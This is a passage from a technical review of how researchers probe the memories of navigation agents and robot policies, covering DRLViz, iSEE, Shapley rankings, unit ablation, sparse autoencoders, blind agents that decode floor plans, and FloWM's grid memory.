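The grey start ruled out the first reading. In the original episode, the unit had been blue because the red armour was in view, which Expert 3 could not have known from that episode alone. Expert 3 therefore concluded that the unit responded to either armour. But the unit stayed orange after the agent collected the green armour, when the red armour should have turned it blue again, so Expert 3 added that the unit also recorded the collection of the green armour.

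A simpler reading fits all five rows. Grey could mean that the agent has seen neither armour, blue that it has seen only the red, and orange that it has seen the green. The unit would then not need to record the collection separately. These episodes cannot distinguish between the two readings, because the agent always sees the green armour before collecting it. An episode in which the agent saw the green armour, turned away without collecting it and then looked at the red could distinguish between them. If the unit stayed orange, seeing the green armour would be enough to keep it orange, whereas if it turned blue, the collection would matter.

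The simpler reading was made to fit episodes already seen, so only new episodes can show whether it holds.

### How iSEE works

Dwivedi and colleagues instead started from a fact about the environment and looked for the units that encode it. Their agents perform two tasks in simulated homes. In PointNav, the agent has to reach a point given as coordinates. In ObjectNav, it has to find an object of a named kind, such as a television. At every step, the simulator can provide data on whether the target is visible, which nearby places the agent could reach, and which places it has already visited. The researchers can therefore pair each memory state with these facts.

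The memory states come from walks guided by people, with every agent following the same route. If each agent chose its own route, a trained agent would cross the house while an untrained one bumped into the nearest wall, and their probes would be tested on different problems. On a shared route, any difference in score comes from the networks. The drawback is that a trained agent may pass through situations it would have avoided on its own.

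The probes are boosted decision trees. The first small tree might check whether unit 40 is above 0.3 and, if so, raise the estimate that the target is visible. Each later tree learns to correct the errors of the trees before it, and the probe adds up the outputs of all the trees to get its answer. Unlike a weighted sum of the units, this kind of probe can express conditions such as "unit 40 counts only when unit 7 is negative". It can also do more of the computing itself, which makes the comparison with untrained agents especially important.

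Dwivedi and colleagues report that the agents' memories encode whether the target is visible, which places are reachable (and so where the obstacles are), and the agent's progress from its starting point. They also probed for visited places but do not highlight a finding about them.

These facts differ in how much memory they require. The current camera image is often enough to tell whether the target is visible or whether a wall blocks the way ahead, so a good score on either shows that the agent registered the information, but not that it stored it for even one step. Whether the agent has been in a room before depends on the past, so a good score there would be better evidence of a map. But here too, the fading traces in an untrained network can produce a high baseline.

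### Ranking units with Shapley values

It is hard to tell which units a probe with hundreds of trees relies on, so iSEE measures each unit's contribution with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the units, and the payoff is the difference between the probe's answer and its average answer.

Suppose the probe says on average that the target is visible with probability 0.20. If it knows only unit A, the estimate rises to 0.80, and likewise for unit B. If it knows both, the estimate is 0.90. Unit A adds 0.60 when it comes first and 0.10 when it comes after B. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.35. Unit B also gets 0.35, and together they account for the whole rise of 0.70. With n units, the formula averages over every order in which they could be added:

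φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here S runs over all sets of units that leave out unit i, and v(S) is the probe's expected output given only the values of the units in S. Averaging the magnitude of φᵢ over many time steps gives a ranking of the units.

If only a few units rank high, a user can plot and watch them during an episode. But a short list shows only how few units the probe needs, and the other units may hold the same information.

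Shapley values can hide such copies. If ten identical units can each raise the estimate from 0.20 to 0.80, and knowing more than one adds nothing, each gets 0.06. A unit that adds 0.10 of its own would rank above each of them, although the information they share adds 0.60. Decision trees can make this worse by always choosing the same copy, which then gets all the credit while the other nine appear irrelevant. In either case, the ranking shows which units the probe relies on, and the agent may use different ones.

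### Removing units

Dwivedi and colleagues therefore also switched units off. Masking certain critical units, one at a time, had a dramatic effect on the agents' behaviour.

Jaunet and colleagues suggest that at least half of a Doom agent's 512 memory units are not essential. The agent had to survive by collecting health packs and avoiding poison, an easier task than the four-item one. They ranked the units by activation and set the lower half to zero. Over 100 episodes, the agent survived for 494 steps on average, compared with 504 with its full memory, and collected just as many health packs. Repeating the test with randomly chosen halves would show whether the low-activation units are especially dispensable or whether any half could be removed.

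An agent may use memory units even if removing them does not change its performance. Suppose the robot from the earlier example turns back at the locked door when units A and B add up to more than 0.5, and both are 1 if it has seen a key. If either unit is removed, the sum is still 1 and the robot turns back. Testing the units one at a time would suggest that neither matters, but if both are removed, the robot walks on.

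One remedy is to remove units in groups, but there are too many groups to try them all. A memory of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, and even 128 units can form about 1.4 trillion groups of eight. *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* therefore tests a random sample. In simulated legged robots with 128 recurrent units, it removes a random group of eight in each of 400 parallel trials while the robot is pushed sideways. It then removes eight more units at a time in each trial until none are left.

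Single-unit tests can also suggest that a unit carries information when it doesn't. A unit that stays at 0.9 in every situation carries none, but setting it to zero may still disrupt the agent's navigation if the rest of the network has adjusted to that value.

DRLViz and iSEE have complementary weaknesses. With DRLViz, a user can see that a supposed record of a collection appeared four steps too early, a detail that an average over many episodes would hide. But the user also picks the episode, the unit and the interpretation. With iSEE, the user fixes the question beforehand and gets a score that can be compared with an untrained agent's, but can find only facts that somebody has thought to label. For example, nobody would have thought to look for a unit with one value for "no armour seen", another for "only the red" and a third for "the green". The two tools could be combined by forming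 a hypothesis with DRLViz and testing it with iSEE on other episodes.

### Units that respond to places

Much recent work on single units draws on neuroscience. Rats have brain cells called place cells, which fire mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025), in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, trained an agent to navigate a maze from first-person images. During learning, its units came to respond to particular places, and the pattern changed with the task. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) shows selected units with similar responses in both an agent that explored a maze itself and a model trained on the routes of real mice.

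A unit that responds to a particular place may indicate where the agent is now, but it is not evidence that the agent remembers where it has been. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2026), in *A deep reinforcement learning account of competition and integration*, study the spatial representations of an agent that has no recurrent memory. Places close together usually look alike, so a unit that responds to a certain view will often respond to a certain place. Even image-recognition networks with random weights contain units that meet the usual criteria for place cells. Excluding the most place-like units also hardly affects how well a probe can read position from the rest.

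Readable position information may also be of little use to the agent. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes agents that search for food, avoid predators and learn to predict their own position. Without this extra prediction goal in training, the structured spatial representations disappeared and probes read position much less accurately, but the agents moved much as before. They did need memory, since agents without recurrent memory got stuck in loops and died sooner.

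Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, got a different result with a recurrent maze agent. Disturbing the most informative dimensions of the agent's memory made its navigation much worse. Such a dimension can combine many units, so disturbing it can affect several copies of the same information at once, which avoids part of the problem with removing units one at a time.

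### From units to features

By 2026, several groups no longer treated single units as the natural thing to read. A network can represent more quantities than it has units, and each unit then mixes several of them. Suppose a green armour in view adds (1, 1) to a pair of units and a red one adds (1, −1). With both in view, the units' values are (2, 0), so the second unit has the same value as when there is no armour at all. Reading the pair along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) still separates the colours.

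A sparse autoencoder is a separate network used to find such directions, which researchers call features. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It is trained to reproduce the original list closely while keeping few features active.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, applied this method to robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. They fixed a list of possible names for features in advance, such as "gripper near the bowl". A feature gets a name only if its precision and recall for that name both meet set thresholds. Precision is the share of the feature's activations during which the named fact is true, and recall is the share of the fact's occurrences during which the feature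 is active. If a feature is active 100 times, 95 of them with the gripper near the bowl, and the gripper is near the bowl 200 times in all, precision is 95% and recall is 47.5%. The name must also meet the same thresholds on episodes not used to choose it.

This makes Expert 3's check of the armour unit a fixed procedure. Feature names stayed accurate from new starting positions and on a new task, while none of the policy's individual units yielded a name. Ahmed and colleagues also forced features to stay active while the robot ran. In the model OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 kinds of movement. The share of steps on which the arm moved in the named way rose from at most 25% to at least 92%.

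Their features also provide a readable timeline. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer cannot tell whether the robot misjudged the bowl's position or closed too early. Their system reports an early decision if "gripper closing next" is active and "gripper near the bowl" is not. How far to trust that report depends on the features' recall. A feature with a recall of 47.5% is inactive more than half the time when its fact is true, so its inactivity is weak evidence that the robot did not register the fact.

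In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) automated the search for flags. They located turning points in the robot's movements, grouped those that recur across episodes, and scored every feature on whether it spikes, switches on or switches off at these moments. They then disabled the best-scoring features one at a time. The table shows how often the robot succeeded, with ranges where they tested several layers. The second model, π0.5, has one part that processes images and language and another that produces the movements.

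| Part of the network | No edit | Best-scoring feature off | Random feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, image and language part | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5, movement part | 96.4% | 0.0–15.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

In OpenVLA, timing helps identify which features matter, because changing features chosen only for high activity lowered success by less than five points. In the movement part of π0.5, changing features chosen for high activity did just as much damage as changing those chosen for their timing, so one can infer little from the collapse about what any of them means. The small effect in the image and language part could be due to redundancy, and Jin and colleagues suggest that one may have to change several features together there.

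They also found that a nearly complete dictionary of features can still miss something essential. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the features reproduced 99.9% of the variation in the activations, but the robot never succeeded when this reproduction replaced the original. In their tests, they therefore changed only the chosen feature's contribution and left everything else as it was, including whatever the dictionary had missed.

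A robot arm that acts on the current image has little to remember, so these features mostly concern what it currently registers. Many recent navigation models do have a memory, which consists of past camera images. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, tested four of these models by blurring the stored images, starting with the oldest, and measuring how far the planned path shifted. In CorrectNav and DualVLN, the path shifted more as the walk went on and as more images were blurred. AwareVLN and NaVILA depended more on recent images. Because the images are blurred before they enter the network, copies inside the network cannot make up for the lost detail, although the written instruction can. The test shows that the old images affect the path, but not what in them the model used.

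## Blind navigation agents: a map recovered from ordinary memory

An agent with a camera can learn much about a building from the current image, which makes it hard to isolate what it remembers. Wijmans and colleagues therefore removed the camera. Their simulated robots sense only their own motion, yet they find their way through unfamiliar houses, and a probe can recover a rough floor plan from their memory.

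### What blindness rules out

In each episode, the simulator places the agent in a scan of a real house and sets a goal relative to the starting point, such as five metres north and two metres west. The agent can step forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop, and it has at most 2,000 steps. A sensor measures how far each action moved and turned it. These measurements contain no errors, unlike those of a real robot. The program adds them up, so at every step the agent receives its position and heading relative to the start. It also always has the goal's position, but it gets no information about what stands in between and no signal when it hits a wall.

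An animal that takes a shortcut may be steering by a landmark, the stars or a smell, and researchers find it hard to rule out all of these. The blind agents have none of these cues. A unit in their memory also cannot be responding to how a place looks, a possibility that made place-like units hard to interpret in agents with cameras.

The agents cannot rely on houses from their training either, because the test houses are new, the memory starts empty in each episode, and the coordinates are measured from that episode's starting point. To see what happens without these precautions, Wijmans and colleagues trained agents in a single house with fixed coordinates. Those agents memorised routes that were almost the shortest possible, but they failed in every other house.

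The agent's memory is a three-layer LSTM. Each layer carries two lists of 512 numbers, so the whole memory holds 3,072 numbers. The reward depends only on getting closer to the goal, reaching it and not wasting steps.

### Path efficiency

Reaching the goal is a weak test of navigation, because an agent might get there only after wandering through the whole house. Researchers therefore also report SPL, or success weighted by path length:

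SPL = (1/N) · Σᵢ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ).

For each of the N episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if the agent stopped at the goal (here, within 20 centimetres of it) and 0 otherwise, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the length of the agent's route. If the shortest route is 10 metres and the agent reaches the goal after 16, the episode scores 0.625, or 62.5 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. An agent has an SPL of 50 if it always reaches the goal by a route twice as long as necessary, or if it takes the shortest route in half the episodes and fails in the other half.

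The blind agents' results come from 1,008 episodes in 18 houses.

| Agent | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9 |
| Wall-following rule, told which way to turn | 100% | 46 |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0 |

The rule in the second row heads straight for the goal until it meets a wall, then follows the wall round to the other side. It would normally have to guess whether to go left or right, so Wijmans and colleagues supplied the better answer every time. It still took much longer routes than the blind agents. But it always arrived, so a high success rate is no evidence of a map. The blind agents' efficiency is more informative, although a cleverer rule might match that too. (The figures in the third row come from a 2021 paper by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, whose agent trained on a larger set of houses.)

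The blind agents also spend most of each episode close to a wall, even though they are rewarded for speed. Wijmans and colleagues suggest they do this because an agent without sight can find obstacles only by bumping into them.

### How far back the memory reaches

To test how much of the past the agent needs, Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt its memory at each step from only its last k observations, starting from zeros. With k = 1 the agent almost never reached the goal, even though the latest observation includes both its position and the goal. Such an agent has no record of having just walked into a wall. Performance kept rising until k reached about 1,000, half the maximum length of an episode. Over 1,000 steps, the agents travel 89.1 metres on average, equivalent to 356 full steps forward. Most of the other steps are turns or collisions.

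An agent trained with its full memory has never met a shortened one, so some of the loss could come from the unfamiliar situation. Wijmans and colleagues therefore also trained agents with a fixed k from the start. These did better than the agents whose memory was cut afterwards, but even at k = 256, the largest value they could train, performance fell short of that with unlimited memory. (They suspect that training with a large k also has side effects that lower performance.)

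Old observations evidently help, but this test cannot show what the agent keeps from them. It might keep a map, or something simpler, such as which side the wall is on and where it began to follow the wall.

### Collisions in ten units

A blind agent can detect an obstacle by comparing its last two positions to see whether it hardly moved when it tried to step forward. Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the agent's memory units, to tell whether the agent's last action had caused a collision. It was right 98% of the time on data it had not been trained on. They penalised large weights so that the probe would rely on few units. With only the ten most heavily weighted of the 3,072 units, it was still right 96% of the time. When they plotted these ten units, the memory states fell into four clusters: one for collisions, one for free steps forward and two for turns.

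Wijmans and colleagues compare the probe's 98% accuracy with the 50% expected from random guessing, which is a low standard. If one step in five ended in a collision, a probe that always predicted "no collision" would score 80%. An untrained network would be a better comparison, because it also receives the agent's position and last action, but they do not report one for this test. Even so, 98% leaves little doubt that the agents register collisions.

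The probe needs these ten units, but the agent may rely on others, a caveat that also applies to iSEE's rankings. The test also covers only the latest action, so it does not show whether the agent still stores the wall's position a hundred steps later.

### Moving a memory into a second agent

In experiments that Menzel published in 1973, a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. Once free, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the route. Wijmans and colleagues devised a version of these experiments for blind agents.

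A first agent walks from a start S to a goal T. The researchers then copy its final memory state into a second agent, which also has to travel from S to T. The paper calls the second agent a "probe", although unlike an ordinary probe it acts in the environment. It has the same design and motion sensor as the first agent, but its own weights, trained on episodes that began with memories copied from the first. Training the second agent does not alter the first, so the first is never trained to store information for the second. The test houses are new to both agents, so the second's only initial information about their layout is what the first stored.

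The second agent reaches an SPL of 85.0, compared with the first agent's 62.9. Only part of this 22-point gain comes from the first agent's memory. Wijmans and colleagues also trained second agents that started with either a memory of zeros or the memory of an untrained network moved along the first agent's route. The untrained memory was no better than the empty one, and the trained memory beat both by 13 points. The second agents in these control groups must therefore have scored about 72, nine points more than the first agent, without its memory.

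Some of those nine points come from how the episodes are counted. When the first agent fails to reach T, there is no finished walk to pass on, so Wijmans and colleagues leave the episode out. This removes 50 of the 1,008 episodes, and those 50 count as zero in the first agent's average. Over the other 958, the first agent's SPL would be about 66 (62.9 × 1,008 / 958). The remaining six points or so must come from something else, perhaps differences in training. All the second agents share these advantages, so the 13-point difference between them comes from the memory. That difference closes almost half the gap between 72 and a perfect score. The trained memory also raised the success rate by four points.

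The memory helped just as much when the second agent started at T and had to return to S. We would expect it to help less in that direction if it contained only a list of moves to repeat. In a harder version, the second agent received no position readings and had to work from the copied memory and its own last action. It still often completed routes of up to five metres.

### Where the shortcuts come from

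Part of the gain comes from skipping detours, stretches in which the first agent went somewhere and came back. Wijmans and colleagues marked detours by hand in 216 episodes and found at least one in 62% of them. The average detour was 101 steps, or 8.2 metres.

To measure how much of this the second agent cuts out, they take each point on the first agent's route, find the walking distance to the nearest point on the second agent's route, and average these distances. They then do the same from the second route to the first, and subtract this second average from the first. Suppose the first agent walks three metres along a corridor, with a detour two metres into a side passage and back. With one point per metre, its route has eight points, and three of them lie in the passage, at distances of 1, 2 and 1 metres from the corridor. If the second agent walks straight down the corridor, the first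 average is 4/8 = 0.5 metres. The second is zero, because the first agent also walked every part of the corridor. The difference is therefore 0.5 metres. In the tests, it was 0.52 metres with the trained memory, 0.23 with the untrained memory and 0.21 with the empty one.

The second agents also cross ground that the first agents did not. In episodes where the first agent was less efficient than average, the second agent's route lay on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's route on the way to T, and 0.55 metres on the way back to S. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the memory anticipates free space, for example when a second agent cuts across a room after the first has walked along two of its sides. This evidence is weaker because an average of 0.32 metres is little more than one step, and because they compare it with zero, although a second agent with an empty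 memory would also stray from the first agent's route.

The transplant shows that the first agent's memory stores information about the route that another network can learn to use. It doesn't show whether the first agent used this information, because the researchers copied the memory after that agent had arrived. In *Learning with a Mole*, Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues later turned the idea into a training method. A blind agent starts with the representation that a sighted agent has built and has to use it to reach a range of goals. Because the blind agent cannot see, it can do well only if the representation contains the information it needs.

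### The decoded floor plan

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a probe to predict a 96 × 96 allocentric occupancy grid from the agent's final memory state. They limited its predictions to cells within 2.5 metres of somewhere the agent had been.

They scored the decoded maps by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two shapes share divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose a grid of 100 cells has 10 free cells, and a decoded map marks 8 cells as free, 6 of them correctly. The two areas share 6 cells and together cover 10 + 8 − 6 = 12, so the IoU is 50%. Counting correct cells would give this map a much higher score of 94%, but it would also give 90% to a map that marks no cells as free, which has an IoU of zero.

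Over 5,000 episodes, maps decoded from the trained agents' memories had an average IoU of 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for memories from an untrained network. Training therefore added a good deal of information, although the maps are rough. If the decoded and true areas are the same size, an IoU of 32.5% means that about half of each overlaps with the other, and an IoU of 12.5% means that 22% does.

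Some of the decoded maps are correct about places the agent never visited. When an agent has walked close to one wall, the map often shows a second wall parallel to it, forming a corridor. The blind agent never touched this second wall, so it cannot have detected it. The probe has learned from its training houses that walls often come in such pairs, and it fills in the second wall after decoding the position of the first from the agent's memory. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that these predictions need knowledge of how houses are built as well as the agent's memory.

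The same reasoning applies to the rest of the map. The agent can only walk through free space, so a probe given only the exact route could mark the space along it as free and guess the surroundings from what it learned in other houses. A larger probe could do more of this guessing itself. The untrained baseline does not rule this out, because an untrained memory may have lost the route too. Comparing the decoded maps with maps drawn from the true route alone would show whether the memory holds any information about the layout beyond where the agent has been.

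### Forgotten detours

The memory does not seem to preserve all parts of the route equally. Wijmans and colleagues trained probes to recover where the agent had been k steps earlier, for values of k up to 256. They divided each error by the distance between the agent's past and present positions:

relative error = |predicted past position − true past position| / |true past position − present position|.

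For positions 100 steps back, the error was 1.0 metre (relative error 0.55). Probes given a memory state from a different walk were off by 3.2 metres (relative error 1.0).

Positions on detours were harder to recover than other positions. To visualize this, the researchers trained another probe to mark every place the agent has visited on a single map, without recording when. In their example, the probe is less confident along the detour than on the rest of the route. They conclude that the agent forgets detours because these parts of the house do not help it reach the goal.

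The method may exaggerate the effect. Relative error is the error divided by the distance to the past position, and a detour makes that distance small by bringing the agent back towards places it has just left. An error of one metre gives a relative error of 0.25 if the past position is four metres away, but 1.0 if it is one metre away. The probes may also have learned that agents usually make progress, in which case they would tend to straighten out loops whatever the memory contained.

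Wijmans and colleagues suggest that forgetting partly explains why second agents skip detours. But a second agent with a complete memory of a dead end would avoid it too. And if the first agent forgot a dead end at once, it could walk straight back in, as the Doom agent in DRLViz did. The first agent might instead remember that one direction is blocked but forget the path by which it found out. A probe trained to predict which openings lead nowhere could test this.

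If the agents forget detours, a gap in a decoded map is hard to interpret. They were rewarded for reaching a goal, not for surveying the house, so an agent may have entered a room missing from the map and forgotten it because it didn't help it reach the goal.

Probes for future positions also show something about the agent's plans. They did better than chance at ten steps ahead, but further ahead they made large errors when the agent was going to turn back. Wijmans and colleagues point out that an agent that had recorded a route as a dead end would not have taken it. The errors therefore suggest that the agent was acting sensibly on an incomplete picture of the house.

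### Networks trained to track their own position

The blind agents receive their position as an input, whereas earlier researchers trained networks to calculate it from movement, a task called path integration. Some of these networks developed units resembling the brain's grid cells, each of which fires at many places that form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Cueva and Wei found such units in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018), although the patterns were often square, according to the review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026). Other networks produced hexagonal patterns, and researchers disputed how much these depended on design choices. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) reports that recurrent networks do not always learn hexagonal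 patterns. It cites 2022 work by Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that earlier successes had depended on hand-crafted outputs or extra training goals. Grid-like units may not be specific to space, since Li, Deng and Wang also found grid-like behaviour in networks without recurrent memory on non-spatial tasks, in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020). More recently, *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) reports hexagonal symmetry scores that rose with training from around zero or below to as much as 0.96. According to the 2026 review, no trained network has been reported to track position by the mechanism used in hand-built models of grid cells. Wijmans and colleagues leave open whether their blind agents have grid-like units.

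### Do agents with cameras keep maps?

Wijmans and colleagues repeated the decoding with an agent that had a depth camera, and the results were contradictory. The untrained network scored slightly higher than the trained agent on IoU, at 42.9% against 40.1%, but the trained agent scored higher on class-balanced accuracy, at 61.8% against 53.1%. Class-balanced accuracy averages the share of free cells and the share of blocked cells that the probe gets right. They could not repeat the transplant, because sighted agents already take nearly the shortest route, so a second agent has little to improve.

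Suppose, for example, that 43 cells in 100 are free. A probe that has learned nothing and marks every cell as free gets an IoU of 43% and a balanced accuracy of 50%. A probe that recognises 60% of the free cells and 64% of the blocked ones gets an IoU of 41% and a balanced accuracy of 62%. Both pairs are close to the reported results, so the untrained network's higher IoU could mean that its probe marked nearly every cell as free. In that case, the trained agent's memory would contain more about the layout than the untrained network's, though still not much. Comparing the blind agents' 32.5% with the score of a map that marks every cell as free would also make it easier to judge.

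Wijmans and colleagues suspect that agents learn to build maps only when nothing easier works. An agent that can see a doorway has less need to remember it. They add that a sighted agent might store something sparser, such as a graph of connected places, and get the details from its camera. Another possible explanation is that the probe had to produce an allocentric map, which would be difficult if a sighted agent's memory is egocentric. The untrained baseline network also receives the depth images, and traces of recent views in its memory would raise the baseline.

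Later work has tested sighted agents outside simulation. Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, studied a real robot with a colour camera, depth sensors and a GRU memory. They trained a probe to draw the three-by-three-metre area around the robot. The decoded maps match the building's floor plan well, even at doors and glass walls. But the researchers joined many small maps using the robot's position estimates, so the match does not show that the memory ever held the whole building. The errors were large where the depth sensors had no coverage and the robot would have had to rely on memory. The small maps may therefore mostly reflect current sensor readings. Scoring only areas that had been out of view for some time, and comparing the result with an untrained baseline, would help to settle this.

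Janny and colleagues also wiped the robot's memory at regular intervals. Its success rate fell from 100% to 85% with a wipe every 30 seconds, 80% with one every ten seconds, and 75% with one every three seconds. Each condition had at most 20 runs, so these differences amount to a few runs. The robot got stuck more often because it had lost track of where it had been. Still, it reached the goal three times in four with at most three seconds of memory, whereas the blind agents almost never did with only their latest observation. This fits the idea that sight can replace much of what a blind agent has to remember. Old memories could also be harmful, as the robot succeeded only 40% of the time without the standard set-up's wipe two metres from the goal.

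An agent's training objective also affects whether a probe can find spatial information. The foraging agents in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* see a window of 9 × 11 squares in a world of 96 × 96, and they do not receive their position. When they were also trained to predict their position, a linear probe could recover where they had been 50 to 100 steps earlier and where they would be 50 to 100 steps later. Without that objective, the probe did no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones. But Jin and Jia trained their maze agent by reward alone and still report signs that it represents direction, distance and the layout of obstacles.

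Extra training goals also improved performance in *Teaching Agents how to Map* (2021), raising the success rate of an agent with an ordinary memory from 16.7% to 43.0% on a task with several objects to find. That agent then did better than one with a built-in map but no extra goals.

Navigation models that keep past camera images can work out the layout when they need it, and may never hold a complete map in their activations. Makowski and colleagues found that blurring these images affected AwareVLN less than NaVILA. They suggest this is because AwareVLN writes out its reasoning about its progress, while NaVILA relies only on the images.

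*See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) presents RepresentNav, a model that generates internal representations through what the paper calls dreaming. The paper reports that a single representation holds "a compact world state", but that description doesn't specify whether the state includes a room the model left a hundred steps ago.

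## The block-world memory: does the map hold the answer or does the probe compute it?

The floor plans that Wijmans and colleagues decoded from their blind agents don't show how much came from the memory and how much the probe filled in. This is easier to test with a built-in map, because its designers decide which cell stands for which place. We therefore know where an object's record should be and can check whether a probe finds it there. McMillen and Yilmaz (2026), in *Grid or Nodes?*, ran such a test on FloWM, a model that has to keep track of moving blocks while they are out of sight.

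FloWM is a world model, meaning it predicts what a camera will show next, given the agent's actions. In *Flow Equivariant World Models*, Lillemark, Huang and colleagues (2026) present FloWM's memory as a generalisation of Neural Map and EgoMap. They point out that the egocentric version of Neural Map is the same as FloWM without its handling of moving objects.

### The task

The environment is a simulated square room with a floor divided into cells. Six blocks of different colours slide across the floor, each at one cell per step along one axis, and bounce off the walls. The agent can move one cell forward or turn 90 degrees. Its camera covers only 60 degrees, so most of the room is out of view at any moment.

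In each video, FloWM first receives 70 camera frames along with the agent's actions, then the next 70 actions without frames. At each of these later 70 steps, a probe predicts which cell each block occupies, relative to the agent. There are 1,090 possible answers (33 × 33 cells, plus "off the grid"), so random guessing would be right less than 0.1% of the time. An answer that is off by even one cell counts as wrong, so with a score of 66%, the memory may still hold some information about where the blocks the probe got wrong are.

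McMillen and Yilmaz call a block "in view" if it lies where the camera would be pointing, even though FloWM receives no frame. About four in five answers concern blocks out of view.

### Five copies of one grid

FloWM's memory is a top-down grid of 33 × 33 cells with the agent at the centre. Each cell holds 256 numbers. The memory keeps five copies of the grid, one for each velocity the designers expected: standing still, or moving one cell per step in one of four directions. This comes to about 1.4 million numbers in total. A block that slides east should be recorded in the east copy, in the cell it occupies.

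Four operations change or read this memory.

**Move** shifts each copy one cell in its own direction, except the standing-still copy, which stays in place. It also shifts or rotates all five copies to compensate for the agent's own movement. If a block slides east for six steps out of the agent's view, its record in the east copy also moves six cells east and still matches the block's position. The designers built in these shifts, and training doesn't change them. Since the agent moves by whole cells and turns by 90 degrees, each old cell lands exactly on a new one, which avoids the smearing that Beeching and colleagues saw when they rotated a grid by a few degrees.

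**Mix** is a small learned convolution that combines the copies. It can pass content between copies and between neighbouring cells. A bounce requires a transfer between copies, because the record of a block that hits the east wall has to move from the east copy to the west copy. The mix applies the same weights at every cell, so the wall's location has to come from what FloWM wrote into the cells earlier.

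**Render** produces the predicted camera frame from the cells in view. The rendering network has no other source of information about the scene, so if a block appears in the predicted frame after the agent turns back, the information about it must have come from the grid.

**Write** enters a frame into the 177 cells in view, in all five copies. During the first 70 steps, this is the camera frame. The prediction steps have no camera frame, so FloWM writes in the frame it has just rendered. McMillen and Yilmaz call this the write-back.

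FloWM does not choose actions, but a planner can use its predictions. In a test by Lillemark and colleagues, a program had to approach a red block. At each step it had FloWM predict the frames for all 64 sequences of three actions, then took the first action of the sequence that showed the most red. Over eight episodes, it stayed within 0.73 cells of the best distance on average. With two other world models, which often predicted blocks that were not there, the same program was 5.6 and 6.4 cells off.

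### Two probes

No number in the grid gives a block's position directly, so reading it requires a probe. Lillemark and colleagues trained a probe of about seven million parameters, and it located blocks with 96% accuracy. Probes of about the same size on two rival models were right less than 1% of the time, so a large probe cannot produce the positions from just any memory. The rival models may have been at a disadvantage, though, because their features follow the layout of the camera image rather than the floor.

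McMillen and Yilmaz rebuilt this probe from its published description and compared it with a much smaller one. They trained a separate copy of each, called a head, for every block colour, and tested all of them on 256 new videos.

The convolutional probe takes the whole grid as input and combines cells in nonlinear ways. Each head has 7.06 million parameters, more than half as many as FloWM itself. The single-cell probe has 1,282 parameters. It scores each cell with a weighted sum of the 1,280 numbers that the cell holds across the five copies, using the same learned weights for every cell, and picks the cell with the highest score. It can therefore find a block only if something in the block's own cell marks it.

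| Probe | In view | Out of view | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 96.5% | 88.6% | 90.2% |
| Single-cell | 95.7% | 66.1% | 72.1% |

For blocks in view, the small probe does almost as well as the large one, so the grid evidently stores these blocks in the right cells, in a form that a weighted sum can detect. For blocks out of view, the small probe scores 22.5 points lower, so at least a quarter of the large probe's correct answers there depend on neighbouring cells or on nonlinear combinations of features. McMillen and Yilmaz conclude that the large, convolutional probe computes part of the answer.

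### Reach or capacity

That conclusion covers several situations. For example, the mix can move content by one cell, so a block's record may have moved into the next cell. The large probe could learn to correct for this, while the small probe would output the wrong cell.

Or the record may be in the right cell but in a form that no weighted sum can detect. Suppose a block is present when exactly one of two features is on. A weighted sum that exceeds its threshold when either feature is on alone will also exceed it when both are on, so the single-cell probe cannot express this rule, though a small nonlinear probe could.

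A third possibility is that the memory contains conflicting records. Near a wall, the east and west copies might each hold a faint trace of the block, but in different cells. The large probe may have learned from its training videos which of the two is usually right. This is the only possibility in which the probe adds knowledge about the room that the memory lacks, as the blind agents' probe did when it drew the second wall of a corridor.

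McMillen and Yilmaz acknowledge that their probes differ both in reach (how many cells they take as input) and in capacity (how complicated a rule they can learn), so the gap cannot be attributed to either one. Testing a linear probe that also takes in the neighbouring cells, and a nonlinear probe confined to a single cell, would help to separate the two. If the linear probe with neighbours scored close to 88.6%, most of the missing records would be only slightly out of place.

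The large probe is also limited in what it can compute, because it sees only the grid at the step in question, without the agent's actions or the time since the block was last visible. Unless the grid also records those, the probe cannot work out the block's current position from an old one. The memory itself must therefore have kept the position mostly up to date.

An untrained baseline would be informative here because the built-in shifts move content correctly whatever the network's weights are. The closest thing to one is a consistency test by Lillemark and colleagues, who decoded a block's position at one step, added its true movement, and compared the result with the position decoded at the next step. The two positions differed by 6.96 cells before training and 0.22 afterwards. But the researchers do not say whether they trained a new probe for the untrained network, and a probe trained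 on one network will usually fail on another even if the information is there.

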